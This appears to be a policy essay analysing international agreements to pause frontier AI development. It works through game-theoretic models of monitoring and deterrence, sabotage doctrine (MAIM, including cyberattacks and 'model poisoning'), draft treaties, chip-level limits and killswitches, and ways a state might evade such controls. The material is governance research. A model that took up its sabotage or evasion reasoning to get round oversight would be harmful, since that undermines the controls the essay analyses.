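Compared with the race, B would gain 2.2 from an unanswered breakout and 1.5 from mutual restraint. With a 12-month window, the agency needs about 0.032 findings a month, or roughly a 3 percent chance of discovering an ongoing breach in any given month. At that rate, it would take 31 months on average to discover one.

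Monitoring that is good enough to deter a calculating rival may not reassure A. If B cheated anyway, through recklessness or because A had misjudged B's payoffs, B would succeed 68 percent of the time. Cutting that to 10 percent would take about 0.19 findings a month, six times the rate that deterrence requires.

### What the two states would pay for

Countries will accept only so much monitoring, because it lowers their payoffs and each can refuse to join. In Gan's example, a monitoring rate of *m* findings a month lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*. A country gains 1.5 from mutual restraint compared with racing, so it will accept at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. At any higher rate, it would rather race.

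At the start of the pause, the least monitoring that deters B costs each country about 0.86, leaving each with about 1.64, more than the 1.0 it would get from racing. But even if both countries paid the most they would accept, the agency would have only a 49 percent chance of discovering B's advance within 12 months. If A's government wanted to be nearly certain of catching B, it could not get B to share the cost of that much monitoring on these terms.

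Together, the two limits set a minimum response window. Deterrence requires at least 0.383/*w* findings a month, and the countries will pay for at most 0.056. These rates are equal when *w* is 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If A has less time than that to respond, monitoring could still deter B in principle, but the countries would not agree to pay for enough of it.

### Why the deterrent weakens over time

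During the pause, companies keep installing chips to serve their customers, and Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. B's AI is no better in month 24 than on the first day, but B has far more chips to improve it with. If B advanced in secret, it would therefore catch up with A's paused programme sooner, and A has to restart before that happens.

| Month of the pause | B's catch-up time (months) | Findings a month needed to deter B | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
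|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The agreement stops being worthwhile at month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls below the critical window. By month 24, each country loses 1.8 to the monitoring needed, more than the 1.5 it gains from restraint, so both would do better by racing. An outside observer would see no warning of this in the two countries' AI systems, because the gap between them has not changed.

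Agreeing to a longer pause, such as Plan A's five years, would not help by itself, and other changes matter much more. When Gan doubles the planned pause from 36 to 72 months in a variant of the model with slower AI progress, the deterrent still runs out at month 19.1.

| Change to the example | Last month in which monitoring can deter cheating at an acceptable cost |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
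| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| A takes one month to restart | 14.8 |
| A takes two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |

If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts for almost all of the 36-month pause. After month 31.8, A is due to restart before B could catch up, so the game no longer applies. Matched safety research helps because it makes restraint safer, and so more valuable to both countries, without making a breakout more attractive.

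The two rows on delay matter for how the agency works. A two-month delay before A restarts makes the agreement end eight months sooner. The effect would be the same whether A spent those two months preparing its data centres or waiting for the agency's board to consider B's explanation.

Another remedy, based on the row on compute growth, would be to freeze the stock of chips as part of the pause. In the model, the catch-up time falls only because this stock grows, so freezing it would keep the response window constant. But both countries would have to give up new computing capacity that they could otherwise use for permitted services, and inspectors would have to make sure that neither was secretly adding chips.

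### Rivals that are closer together

In Gan's model, the follower is six months behind the leader but needs 12 months to catch up once the leader stops. At first, 81 percent of the follower's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. Its progress slows as it catches up because it has less left to copy and must rely on its own slower research.

A has less time if B relies less on copying. If copying supplies only 41 percent of B's initial progress, B catches up in 7.6 months and the deterrent runs out at month 2.5. If B has as much compute as A and copies nothing, it catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would then take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than the countries would pay for, so the agreement never starts. At half the monitoring cost, the agreement could start but would last only about five months by Gan's formula.

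When the two rivals are equally capable, any secret advance immediately puts the cheat ahead. Monitoring can therefore deter cheating only if a breakout must produce a substantial lead to be worthwhile. If the cheat needs a lead equal to the first 12 months of full-speed progress, the deterrent lasts until month 12.4. If six months' progress is enough, the agreement cannot start.

These cases may be closer to reality than the main example. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the AI policy researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney think the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI. If so, how much B depends on American ideas would matter as much as the length of the American lead.

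How long the deterrent lasts also depends on the division of power after a race. In Gan's main example, each country gets half the control over advanced AI, whether they race or both show restraint. If A expects 55 percent instead, B gets less from restraint and is more tempted to break out, so the deterrent ends at month 10.8. At 60 percent, it ends at month 2.9.

### How far to trust these dates

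Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration and had no evidence to guide some of them, so month 18.9 is not a forecast for any real treaty. The direction of the result is more reliable than the date, because the response window shrinks as compute grows in every variation that gives A some time to respond at the start.

B might not gain much by overtaking a paused rival. Gan assumes that A loses its strategic position as soon as B passes it. But in the same calculations, even if B cheats from the first day and A waits out the full 36 months, A is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, because its research is much faster once it restarts. The model therefore fits a world in which B could exploit a temporary lead, perhaps militarily, before A recovered. If all that mattered was who built such AI first, B's breakout would not be decisive and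 A would have less to fear from it.

Whether B should believe A's threat to restart also depends on how dangerous A thinks a race would be. With the payoffs above, A gains 1.2 in recovered control by restarting and loses 0.8 to extra development and risk, so the threat is credible. But in Gan's scenario, where a full race ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time, A would rather let B advance than join in. Knowing this, B could cheat openly, and no amount of monitoring would deter it. In that scenario, safety research makes the threat credible after 6.1 months, and the agreement can then last until month 10.4. When Gan assumes a much milder danger, the threat is credible from the start, but avoiding a race is worth so little that the countries almost immediately stop being willing to pay for monitoring. The threat to restart can therefore deter cheating only if a race is dangerous enough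 that both sides want to avoid it, but not so dangerous that either would refuse to join.

Gan also assumes that every finding is true, but in the earlier example of 2,000 sites, most alarms were false. If the agency had a 1 percent chance each month of wrongly finding a breach, and A always responded by restarting, the pause would have a 21 percent chance of collapsing within two years even if nobody cheated. False findings also weaken deterrence, because B gains less from complying if it may end up in a race anyway.

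The model counts the resources spent on monitoring but not the secrets an inspected state might lose. Net of that spending, each country is only about 0.64 better off at the start of the pause than it would be in a race. If B expected to lose secrets it valued at more than that, it would refuse to join.

Even when monitoring is good and cheap enough, both countries may still race. A country that expects its rival to advance does better by advancing too, since pausing risks leaving it with a payoff of 0.6. Monitoring in effect turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. The agency can make it rational for A and B to trust each other, but it cannot ensure that they do.

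Finally, in Gan's model, B cannot change course once it advances. A real government would have other options. Iklé warned that a violator may expect to discourage, circumvent or absorb the injured party's reaction. After being caught, B might close one data centre, blame a contractor and offer extra inspections, giving A's leaders reasons to hold off until they lost the chance to respond. However, Gan notes that repeated renewals of an agreement could make cooperation easier, since a country that cheats now loses the benefit of future restraint.

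### Sabotage instead of a race

A could respond to B's advance by damaging B's programme instead of restarting its own. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed basing deterrence on that threat, which they called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. According to Delaney's summary in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, they forecast that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival alone builds superintelligence, and will therefore use cyberattacks or even missile strikes to prevent it.

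A state would begin with spying and covert interference, and escalate only if its rival pressed on. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes escalation from cyberattacks and "model poisoning" (corrupting the rival's AI models) to destroying data centres or chip supply chains. Ideally, neither side carries out its threats of sabotage, because both avoid projects that would provoke them. This is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's programme and is able to disrupt it.

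Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish MAIM, which threatens to stop a dangerous project before it succeeds, from nuclear deterrence, which threatens retaliation after an attack. Wildeford and Delaney object that retaliation would be less reliable than in the nuclear case and that the victim might not know who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja use the distinction to reply that MAIM needs neither retaliation nor attribution, since a developer that expects sabotage has a reason to hold back whoever the saboteur might be. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, written for TIME by those who first proposed MAIM, draws the distinction less carefully and urges the United States to make clear that destabilising projects "will provoke retaliation".

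Iklé's objection applies to sabotage too. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that the threat of sabotage may not deter a determined state, because it would be about as badly off if it stopped its programme as if the programme were sabotaged, so it has little to lose by continuing.

Gan's payoffs can illustrate the problem, although he does not model sabotage. Suppose that A's attack puts both countries back in the pause and B loses only the extra 0.6 it spent on development. B would end up with 1.9, compared with 1.0 if A had restarted the race. To deter B, the agency would then need a 54 percent chance of catching it in time, instead of 32 percent. An attack that destroyed B's chips would do B more damage and deter it better, but would also be more likely to start a war.

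Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage would be useful even if it failed to deter a state. Having to spend resources on protecting its programme would slow the state down, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They also doubt that any state would press on if it expected sabotage in response. The first part of the reply is reasonable, but it defends sabotage as a way to physically delay a rival and does not show that the threat would stop the rival from trying.

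### Acting on poor information

Sabotage requires a state to know when its rival is close to something dangerous. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that the United States and China could know this reliably. He argues that chips and data centres are unreliable signs of progress. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed much less computing infrastructure than its American rivals. Progress may also come in bursts, at many laboratories at once, so intelligence services could miss a breakthrough or discover it too late.

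False alarms could be just as dangerous. Washington might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing programme, mistake it for a push towards superintelligence, and attack. Arnold also argues that if each side expects the other to attack on suspicion of a breakthrough, each has a reason to attack first. Spying itself may raise tensions, since a spy who can measure a rival's progress can often steal its methods too.

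Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs increase the risk of conflict, but say that the race to superintelligence creates these problems whether or not states adopt MAIM. They expect MAIM to reduce the danger by encouraging governments to explain what would provoke them, escalate in small steps and accept verification. This is a fair answer to anyone who assumes that states would be safe without MAIM. But a false alarm does more harm when the prepared response is sabotage than when it is another inspection or a resumed programme. An agency that gave both sides better information would help with Arnold's problem if they believed it.

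Rivals may also have too little time to respond. MAIM's supporters mainly want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. David Abecassis argues that this could produce superintelligence in days or weeks, before a rival could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years, and that states could set earlier limits if necessary. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the AI safety research institute MIRI, identifies the underlying assumption that others can detect and interrupt some level of progress before it leads to AI that is smarter than humans, so sabotage also depends on having enough time to respond.

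MAIM also needs AI projects to remain vulnerable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against Racing to AGI*, warn that if states protected their projects well against cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states to avoid hardening their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. A government that expects sabotage would find this advice hard to follow, especially since the same protections would keep out thieves.

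Some RAND researchers would do the opposite. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance, as an alternative to threatening preventive war. Resilience seems the safer choice if the main danger is a mistaken attack, because an attack that would achieve little is less tempting. It would be the worse choice if B really were about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, because A would have fewer ways to stop B short of war.

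### Whether this counts as enforcement

If a monitoring-only agency reports that B is cheating, A could respond by restarting the race or by sabotaging B. Restarting, unlike sabotage, leaves B's chips alone and only ends A's own restraint. Both sides then lose the benefits of the pause. If that prospect is enough to deter both from cheating, the pause is a self-enforcing agreement, which each side keeps without an outside enforcer because breaking it would leave that side worse off.

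Sabotage physically stops the violation, so it is enforcement by the rival. The agency still only monitors, but the system as a whole includes the power to constrain or disarm, which A holds. Hendrycks and Khoja partly accept this description, saying that the more stable forms of MAIM would include verification and enforcement. Simpler forms would not need a treaty, so A would be enforcing a limit that it had set itself and B had never accepted. This is one reason Rehman and colleagues call the threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja call it self-defence because they see the bid for total dominance as the real aggression.

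A treaty could change who authorises an attack. In 2023 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even in a country that had not joined. Such an attack would have broader support than one ordered by A alone, but the target country might be no more willing to accept it.

A state may still use force even if the agency only monitors. A can use B's declarations to decide when to restart its own programme, but also to locate B's data centres. As B needs less time to catch up, the agency becomes more likely to report cheating too late for A to stay ahead by restarting. A strike on the data centres might still work at that point, so sabotage may become more tempting the longer the pause lasts.

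## What power to constrain or disarm would consist of

If A would restart too late and an attack would be too dangerous, A might prefer an agency that could stop B's breach itself. To do that, the agency would need to control something B's programme depends on, such as the trade that supplies its chips, the chips themselves or the building that houses them.

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) calls this kind of control "international verification", although it includes enforcement. In the paper's example, large training runs would be impossible without the international body's permission.

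### Two draft agreements

Two drafts show how states might write such powers into law. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November 2025. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book arguing that superintelligence built with anything like today's techniques would lead to human extinction. The drafts share much of their wording, and both present their numbers as best guesses.

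The MIRI agreement and the book's draft both measure training in operations, the individual calculations that chips perform. They ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than developers used for models near the state of the art in August 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴. People could keep using the 50 to 100 existing models above the limit, but nobody could train them further with more than 10²³ operations. Runs below 10²² would need no permission. For runs in between, the MIRI agreement requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, although its commentary describes only a duty to report. In the book's draft, governments report these runs to the agency, which has 30 days to object or ask for more time.

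Each state would also have 120 days to move any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared facilities that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s together cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a developer could not easily train a forbidden model on a cluster small enough to be exempt.

Better algorithms would weaken this protection. The MIRI agreement cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for two years, a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations would take about 1.1 × 10²³, and the same 16 chips could train it in 81 days. Both drafts therefore also restrict research into better training methods. They let the agency's head tighten the compute limits immediately, for up to 30 days, before the governing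 council has to approve the change.

The drafts differ mainly in who governs the agency.

| | MIRI agreement | Draft accompanying *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The United States and China, by consensus; either can veto the technical staff's decisions | A 15-member council, including the UN Security Council's five permanent members, mostly by majority |
| Who inspects | Member states, coordinated by the technical staff | The agency |
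| What the agency can order | Pausing a training run, switching off or slowing chips, giving up hardware | The same |
| What it might do directly | Disable chips remotely, if they have the necessary equipment | The draft does not mention remote disabling |
| What it leaves to states | Sanctions, seizing chips, cyberattacks and military strikes | The same |

Neither agency has forces of its own, so most of their orders work only if B obeys them. If A and B are the United States and China, the MIRI agreement appears to let B block even a finding against itself, because the council acts only by consensus. A would then have to enforce the limit alone, as it would under a monitoring-only agency. In the book's draft, a majority could rule against B, but other states would still have to carry out any punishment B resisted.

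The drafts set short deadlines. B has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council then orders a challenge inspection, B must open the site within 24 hours. Inspectors could be inside about a week after the complaint if the council decided immediately.

### Sanctions and market access

If the agency finds B in breach, the mildest penalty is for other states to stop selling it chips. Under both drafts, the agency can call for sanctions but member states have to impose them. They could ban sales within days and lift the ban just as quickly, which makes sanctions suitable when the evidence is good but not conclusive.

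However, an embargo does not affect the chips B already has. If B's 50,000 chips are enough for the forbidden training run, it can finish the run under sanctions. An embargo does stop B's compute from growing, and in Gan's model that growth shortens A's response window. Sanctions would therefore be more useful for preserving the window than for ending a breach under way. Since AI chips typically last only a few years, a long embargo would eventually shrink B's stock, unless B could make its own. That is one reason the MIRI agreement requires both council members to approve any transfer of chip-making equipment, while it presumes approval for chip sales between members.

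The two rivals may not be equally able to impose sanctions. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain that American chip controls work because companies around the world rely on American chip-design software and would lose access to it if they broke the rules. China has no similar control over the software American companies use. An agreement that relied on chip sanctions would therefore reassure Washington more than Beijing. It might not reassure Washington for long, because other countries may develop their own software.

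Sanctions also tend to erode, because companies want to sell to the excluded country and governments overlook violations by their friends. After the Cold War, the weaker Wassenaar Arrangement replaced the Western countries' strict export controls on the Communist bloc. Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that such controls may take more effort to maintain as the danger recedes, because governments see less reason to pay for them.

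A certification scheme would widen the penalty from chips to the whole AI market. The agency would certify countries that supervise their developers properly, and members would refuse to trade in chips or AI services with uncertified countries. The two drafts impose similar restrictions based on membership. Only members may own large quantities of AI chips, and the presumption is that members will refuse to sell chips to outsiders. MIRI's commentary adds that members could also stop outsiders from renting their chips over the internet or using their AI models.

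Withdrawing B's certificate would hurt its companies within months, as they lost customers and suppliers, but it would do much less to a secret military project with no foreign customers. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly argue that national safety standards restrain companies better than they restrain secretive defence establishments. If B were the United States or China, members would also cut themselves off from one of the two leading AI powers. The most likely failure is that members would grant each other exemptions until the certificate meant little.

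### Chips with built-in limits

The agency could make B's chips unable to perform a forbidden training run, instead of punishing B for one. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a design in which a second processor sits beside each AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure and checks what the chip is doing. The second processor could simply issue trustworthy reports, which would be monitoring, or it could block any job that broke the agreed rules, such as a training run above the limit. Trying to open the enclosure would disable the device.

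The limit is software, so states can change it. The processor accepts new rules only if they carry digital signatures from the approving states, each of which keeps its own secret key. In the simplest version, the approvers are a few major states or blocs and all must sign, so neither A nor B can loosen or tighten the limit alone.

Each set of rules expires after a fixed period, perhaps three months, and a chip without current rules locks. Expiry stops B from carrying on under old, looser rules, but it also lets one approver shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign the next set. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a majority of approvers extend the existing rules.

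This solution fails when there are only two approvers. If one signature is enough for an extension, B can agree to stricter rules and then secretly extend the old ones for some of its own chips. If both signatures are necessary, either side can threaten to block extensions for all the chips. Adding approvers helps, but a group of them might then act together against a rival. If four of five signatures were enough, four states could write a rule that slowed the type of chip the fifth used. Major states would therefore probably insist on a veto.

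An operating licence would be a blunter tool. A chip would work only while its licence was current, so whoever issued the licence could stop the chip by not renewing it. If A and B each had to license the other's chips, each could shut down much of the other's computing. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a less explosive version of MAIM, the proposal to deter dangerous AI projects by threatening sabotage. Licensing would also help with chips that B claimed to have lost, because unlicensed chips would be useless wherever they were.

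MIRI's commentary also mentions licences, along with "killswitches" that would let either side permanently shut off the other's clusters. A killswitch would act faster than an expiring licence, but a false alarm could disable a data centre for good.

All these devices depend on both sides trusting the hardware. A hidden flaw might let its designer escape the limit or disable a rival's chips. One remedy is to use two processors, made by opposing blocs, and lock the chip if their outputs differ. Another is to pick one in every thousand finished devices at random and test it thoroughly. If B slipped 1,000 rigged chips into production, the sample would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one. For 5,000 rigged chips the chance is over 99 percent, so sampling is best at catching fraud on the scale that a large training run needs. The test would also have to be able to identify a rigged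 chip.

The complete system is still a design. Commercial security processors exist, but their makers rarely plan for attacks by a determined state. MIRI's commentary cites a 2024 estimate that chip controls able to withstand secret cheating by a capable state would take two to five years to develop, and weaker versions would take months. MIRI knew of no significant progress since then. It thought that fitting the controls to existing chips might take one to two years if inspectors already knew where the chips were.

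### What the first cheat would gain

Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable than one based on built-in limits, even though built-in limits look stronger. If party A discovers party B cheating under a verification agreement, A can respond immediately because its chips are unrestricted. With built-in limits, B might secretly find a way round the restrictions while A's chips were still locked, and could then refuse to sign the new rules that would unlock them.

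Their test compares keeping the agreement, which is worth 1 to each side, with being the first to break it. Let *W* be the value of winning the race that follows, *c* the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, and *p* the chance that the first to cheat wins if there is no catastrophe. Losing is worth nothing. Neither side has a reason to cheat if

*W* × (1 − *c*) × *p* < 1

If winning is worth 1.5, keeping the agreement is worth 1, and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, the agreement is stable as long as whoever cheats first has less than a 74 percent chance of winning. Suppose B would have a 60 percent chance under verification, because A could respond quickly, but an 80 percent chance if built-in limits locked A's chips. Cheating would then be worth 0.81 to B under verification and 1.08 with the built-in limits, so B would be tempted to cheat only with the limits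 in place.

The result depends heavily on how much states want to win. If winning is worth 2, the cheat's chance of winning has to stay below 56 percent. A one-in-three chance of catastrophe would raise that threshold to 75 percent. The model also assumes that losing to a rival is no better than a catastrophe, which Aarne and Petrie admit is unrealistic. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the threshold in the main example would fall from 74 to about 68 percent, because B would have less to fear from a race.

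Verification leaves both sides with large stocks of unrestricted chips, which they could immediately use for dangerous training if the agreement collapsed. Built-in limits would also be better than verification if a brief breach could give one side a decisive strategic advantage before the other could react. Aarne and Petrie thought this implausible in 2025, because with nearly real-time verification the side in breach might have only hours.

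That reply assumes verification would be much faster than inspectors could manage today, and it relies on the same undeveloped hardware as the built-in limits. With only site visits and cameras, B might cheat for months before A found out. Whoever cheated first could then have a high chance of winning under either design, which would weaken the case for preferring verification.

### Chips in another country's custody

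Without special hardware, the agency could still constrain B by controlling where its chips are. Gathering them into declared facilities helps inspectors watch them, but if those facilities are in B, B's police control access to them. MIRI's commentary suggests moving important AI infrastructure to third countries, whose governments could confiscate or destroy it if the owner left the agreement.

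Keeping B's chips in another country would be a powerful constraint. After a finding against B, the host could cut the power within hours, and restore it if the finding turned out to be wrong. B could not get its chips running again without persuading the host or invading it.

A host would be hard to find. MIRI's one-sentence suggestion names no country. The host would need to resist bribes and threats from both rivals, and B would depend on it for the AI services its economy used every day. If each chip draws about a kilowatt, the world's 20.2 million frontier chips would need roughly 20 gigawatts, far more than a small neutral country could supply. Custody might be more practical for a limited number of chips, such as those in the most powerful clusters.

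States would also worry about what happened if the agreement collapsed. Emery-Xu and colleagues list this among five things that any verification scheme has to account for. The others are how long it takes to discover a breach, how long a breakout takes, whether states could disrupt the project in between, and how to get from the present situation to the proposed one. Third-country custody would make it easier to disrupt a breakout, but it handles collapse badly, because if the host sided with A, B would lose its chips when it needed them most.

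### Closing and dismantling data centres

Both drafts give the agency a simpler power over chips on B's own territory. If the agency cannot verify that the chips are doing only permitted work, they must be switched off, and inspectors or sensors check that they stay off. The agency does not have to prove that B cheated, so the unexplained electricity might be enough to require a shutdown.

This reverses the burden of proof and avoids a long argument over evidence, but honest states will sometimes lose the use of a data centre because the inspectors' methods are poor. The drafts offer a milder version in which the agency slows the chips or the connections between them, leaving them usable for permitted services. Under the MIRI agreement, the United States and China could each veto such orders, including orders against their own data centres.

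The site closes as soon as B turns off the power, and B can reopen it just as quickly by expelling the inspectors and turning the power back on. If B did so, it could no longer claim a misunderstanding. An order to close the site may therefore be useful even if B ignores it, because B must either stop or defy the agreement openly, and A learns which within a day or so.

Disarmament goes further by removing the chips. Under both drafts, the council can order a violator to give up hardware, and a broken chip counts as a working one until the agency certifies its destruction. Destroying a chip is permanent, but B can buy or make replacements, so how long disarmament lasts depends on what happens to the factories. MIRI estimates that if states dismantled both the existing chips and the supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. MIRI chose to leave both in place so that people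 could keep using today's AI, accepting that this would make a breakout faster.

Removing a model is harder than removing chips because B can copy the model's weights, and the agency could never be sure that it had found every copy. MIRI considers it infeasible to stop people using models whose weights have already been published.

The drafts also require a state to disarm when it leaves. It must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over its large clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. This would prevent a state from building up its computing power under the agreement and then leaving with it. But a state may leave only if it believes its supreme interests are in danger, and such a state seems particularly unlikely to hand over its chips.

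### Destruction by force

If B ignores every order, both drafts allow other states to take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in an emergency, states should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The attacker has to explain its action publicly, limit it to stopping superintelligence and end it once the threat is over. The other members, including the target, promise not to retaliate.

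A strike could destroy a known data centre within hours of the decision, without B's cooperation. It would not reach undiscovered chips, and nobody could undo the damage if the finding was wrong. MIRI acknowledges in its commentary that gathering chips in declared facilities makes them easier to strike, and counts this as an advantage because it should deter cheating. But B might see it as a reason to keep some chips elsewhere.

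MIRI argues that writing these powers into the agreement makes the threat clearer and lets states set limits on it. This improves on MAIM, in which each side has to guess what would provoke the other. But the drafts require only "credible evidence" of a violation, and the attacking state decides whether it has any, without needing a finding from the agency. The council reviews the attack only afterwards, and under the MIRI agreement's consensus rule, the United States or China could apparently block any criticism of its own strike.

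The promise not to retaliate is the weakest part of the scheme. If B had already broken its promise to limit AI, A could hardly rely on B to keep a promise to accept an airstrike. Neither draft provides for taking control of a violator's territory to disarm it completely, as foreign powers did in Germany after the Second World War, and both prohibit permanent occupation.

### One joint project

All these powers apply to national AI programmes that continue to exist. Under an international monopoly, a single body would take over the most advanced AI development and share the benefits among its members, so A and B would no longer have frontier programmes for the agency to constrain.

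Emery-Xu and colleagues think an international monopoly on frontier development would need less intrusive monitoring than a training limit. Under a training limit, A and B keep large clusters, and inspectors have to check whether each job is permitted. Under a monopoly, only the international body may have the computing power for frontier development. If inspectors found 50,000 undeclared AI chips in B, that would be a violation whatever the chips were doing, so nobody would need to examine B's code. The agency would still have to track chips around the world.

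The idea comes from the early nuclear age. In 1946 the Acheson–Lilienthal report, a US government study that led to the Baruch Plan, concluded that inspection alone offered "no prospect of security". The report predicted endless disputes over which uses of nuclear science were acceptable and proposed international control of the dangerous activities instead.

For AI, how much a joint body would reduce monitoring depends on how everyday services are run. If A and B kept the chips that run existing models, inspectors would again have to check that nobody was using them for training. To avoid this, the joint body would have to run everyday AI services as well, or countries would have to use chips that could not easily train large models. Either would reduce their independence more than giving up a few research laboratories.

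A monopoly also puts all advanced AI development in one project. If one member seized the project's data centres or gained control of its staff, that member would have the most advanced AI, and its rivals would have no programme of their own to respond with. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that powerful states fear such a takeover. They also warn that international bodies tend to reflect the balance of power at the time of their creation, and that members contest them more as that balance changes.

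A joint project might not be safe either, since it could still build a superintelligence it could not control. MIRI would therefore stop development first, and lists a cautious, globally monitored project among the possible conditions for lifting the ban. Aarne and Petrie think a joint project is a lot to ask of governments, but that one might grow out of agreements to share AI models or to let states veto each other's projects. Emery-Xu and colleagues do not choose between a monopoly and the alternatives, because they think it is too early to know which is most feasible.

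### Comparing the powers

The table estimates how each power would work against B, assuming that the necessary hardware and institutions existed.

| Power | Speed after a decision | Can it be reversed? | Does it need B's cooperation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade and chip sanctions | Days to impose, months or years to work | Yes | No, but suppliers have to cooperate |
| Loss of certification or market access | Days to announce, months to work | Yes | No, but other members have to cooperate |
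| Built-in chip limits | Immediate, because the chip blocks the job | Yes, with new signed rules | Only beforehand, to install the chips |
| Operating licences | When the current licence expires | Yes | Only beforehand |
| Third-country custody | Hours to days | Yes, unless the host destroys the chips | Only beforehand, to move the chips |
| Closure on B's territory | About a day | Yes, including by B | Yes, throughout |
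| Supervised destruction of chips | Weeks to months | No, though B may replace them | Yes, throughout |
| Destruction by force | Hours to days | No | No |
| International monopoly | Works in advance, by removing national programmes | With difficulty | Yes, to set it up and track chips |

Only built-in limits, licences and third-country custody could stop an unwilling B quickly without an attack. All three require B to give up some control over its chips before any dispute begins, and the first two also require hardware that engineers have not finished. An agency that A and B set up in a hurry would have to rely on sanctions, other states' armed forces and orders that B could ignore.

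## Whether restraint needs an outside enforcer

A and B would have to give up a good deal of control to create an agency that could stop either of them, so it matters whether they need one. The case for an outside enforcer depends on four claims:

- Cheating pays B even if A keeps the pause.
- A's own response would come too late, or B doubts that it would come at all.
- An outside enforcer could stop or punish B in time.
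- The enforcer's action would not itself start a war.

An outside enforcer is unnecessary if one side has no wish to cheat, or if the other can deter it alone. An enforcer does not help if it cannot act in time, and it makes things worse if its action leads to war.

### Whether cheating pays when the rival complies

In the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, the answer depends on whether a country gains more by speeding up alone than it loses from the added risk of catastrophe. Each country develops AI either carefully or fast. Suppose, for illustration, that coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and a careful country has a 20 percent chance of beating a fast one. Two careful countries have an equal chance of coming first. By speeding up alone, a country raises its chance from 50 to 80 percent, which is worth 0.3 × (10 − 2) = 2.4. But if either country goes fast, the added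 risk of catastrophe harms both. If that loss is 1 for each country, speeding up alone brings a net gain, and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is 3, neither has a reason to speed up while the other is careful.

Even when the cost is 3, a country that expects its rival to go fast will do the same. In the model, one fast country is as dangerous as two, so going fast too adds no risk and restores an even chance of winning. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two fast countries were more dangerous than one.

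When the countries choose again in every round, the threat of a race can replace an enforcer. Suppose that each round has some chance of producing AGI and that a country that speeds up once provokes a permanent race. With the same payoffs, a loss of 1 from catastrophe and equal earnings before AGI arrives, B gains from cheating only if AGI has more than about a 42 percent chance of arriving in the round when it cheats. Below that threshold, B will probably lose its head start before it wins, and its expected gain is too small to justify the shared risk. A round is in effect the time A takes to notice and respond. Good monitoring shortens that time, making AGI less likely to arrive within it, and can therefore replace an enforcer until AGI is very near.

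Katzke and Futerman think that well-informed governments would not want to cheat. In their illustration, two states, A and B, each get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. The argument also requires that a state racing alone gets little, say 2, and that one holding back alone gets 0. B then does better by holding back if it sees at least an 11 percent chance that A will too. If racing alone were worth 9, B would need to be 50 percent sure of A. If it were worth more than 10, B would do better by racing however sure it was of A.

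Their conclusion therefore depends on how little a state would gain by racing alone. They expect that gain to be small partly because the rival might attack before the project is finished. Such an attack would be enforcement by the rival rather than by an agency. They come close to admitting this when they write that the spectre of conflict "may be enforcement enough". If B stopped fearing an attack, racing alone might look much more attractive.

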